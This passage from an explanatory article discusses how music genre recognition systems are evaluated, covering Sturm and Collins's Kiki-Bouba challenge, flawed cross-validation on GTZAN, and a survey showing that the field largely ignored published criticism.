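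The challenge has four tasks: detect that an unlabelled collection contains two kinds of music, identify which kind each new piece is, find similar qualities in real music, and compose new pieces. In every task, a system has to use musical characteristics such as form, harmony or rhythm. For example, it might detect the slow, plodding rhythm of Bouba in some jazz funeral music.

Sturm and Collins then built a system that labelled all 500 test pieces correctly by measuring only how often the waveform crossed zero. They rejected it, arguing that people don't describe music in terms of zero crossings.

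Zero crossings are a slightly unfair example of a useless cue, because they reflect noisiness, and Sturm and Collins deliberately gave Kiki percussive, bright sounds. The system probably found a crude trace of one of the differences they had built in. Still, the example showed that a system can fail to learn the interesting differences even with perfect labels and unlimited data.

Sturm and Collins's programs could also mix the two genres, which they mentioned as a way to make the challenge harder. Mixing would also make an excellent test, because a piece with Kiki's form and Bouba's sounds would show whether a system was using form or sound. Generating such a piece would cost far less than hiring musicians to record two versions.

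"The Kiki-Bouba Challenge" anticipates the objection that a system trained on invented genres, Kiki and Bouba, would be no use for real music. It concedes that the finished system would probably be useless, but argues that the methods used to build it would have been shown to work. If those methods can't cope with Kiki and Bouba, it argues, there is no reason to expect them to cope with real genres. This is a good reason to be wary of methods that fail the challenge, but a weaker reason to trust methods that pass, since real genres are much less tidy.

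By 2016, people in the field broadly agreed that evaluation had to improve. Seventeen researchers had said so in a 2013 "roadmap", which called for meaningful tasks and methods. Sturm reviewed five common proposals: larger datasets, better figures of merit, more statistical testing, more cross-validation, and a central evaluation service with quick and open results. He thought all of these treated symptoms, and that researchers should first work out whether a test is relevant to their question.

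His own priority was the formal design of experiments, a branch of statistics. Experimenters who use it plan which units will receive which treatment, so that nothing else varies along with the treatment. In one of Sturm's examples, a university compares remote with local teaching. If most of the remote students are mathematics majors, the comparison mixes the effect of the teaching with the effect of the students' background.

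Music experiments do not fit this scheme easily. Tzanetakis and Cook repeated ten-fold cross-validation 100 times on GTZAN, but the repetitions were not independent measurements. They all used the same 1,000 excerpts, and any two systems within one repetition shared eight of the ten parts as training data. The textbook calculation assumes independence, so it would put the random error of the average at a tenth of that of a single measurement and make the result look far more certain than it was.

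Sturm admitted that the task was harder than he had first imagined and would take a team of specialists many years, which made it hard for others to take up. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues' 2019 intervention procedure is a more practical step toward the same goal, but it deals only with confounds that someone already suspects.

### How much the field changed

Green and colleagues designed their survey to continue Sturm's, which covered genre research up to 2012. The table compares the publications that included experiments. "Classify" refers to the usual method of comparing a system's answers with the dataset's labels.

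| | Up to 2012 | Mostly 2013–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Publications with experiments | 435 | 545 |
| Used the Classify design | 397 (91%) | 514 (94%) |
| Reported accuracy | 385 (89%) | 449 (82%) |
| Used GTZAN | 100 (23%) | 254 (47%) |

The share of experiments that used GTZAN doubled in the decade after Sturm published its faults. Green and colleagues looked closely at 250 papers from after 2012 that reported accuracy on GTZAN in the usual way. Only 62 of them acknowledged the faults, and 46 of those essentially ignored or dismissed them, in some cases because GTZAN was a popular benchmark. Fifteen publications used the fault-filtered split by Kereliuk and colleagues.

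The wider criticism had even less effect. Of all 560 publications, 163 cited at least one of 26 works critical of genre recognition, and 77 engaged with the criticism in some way, if only by applying an artist filter. Only 17 engaged meaningfully with Sturm's argument against the Classify design, and Green and colleagues knew of no publication that disputed the argument. Few other researchers, if any, appear to have taken up the Kiki-Bouba challenge.

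Sturm co-wrote this survey, so he was partly counting responses to his own work, but the team released its catalogue for others to check. ISMIR (2024), the field's main conference, published an accompanying comment, which agreed with much of the survey and criticized such research as often "more concerned with Information Retrieval than with Music".

The survey is strong evidence about genre recognition and much weaker evidence about music research as a whole. Only 43 of the publications came from ISMIR. The conference papers appeared at about 235 conferences, and 195 of those had only one of the papers. Green and colleagues suggest that genre recognition may have become a convenient exercise for computer scientists in general, while music specialists moved on to autotagging, which the survey does not cover. The survey's citation counts also miss researchers who control for artists or tempo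 without citing Sturm.

Many of these authors may never have heard of the criticism. Until at least March 2022, the original GTZAN download page mentioned none of the faults that Sturm had begun cataloguing ten years earlier.
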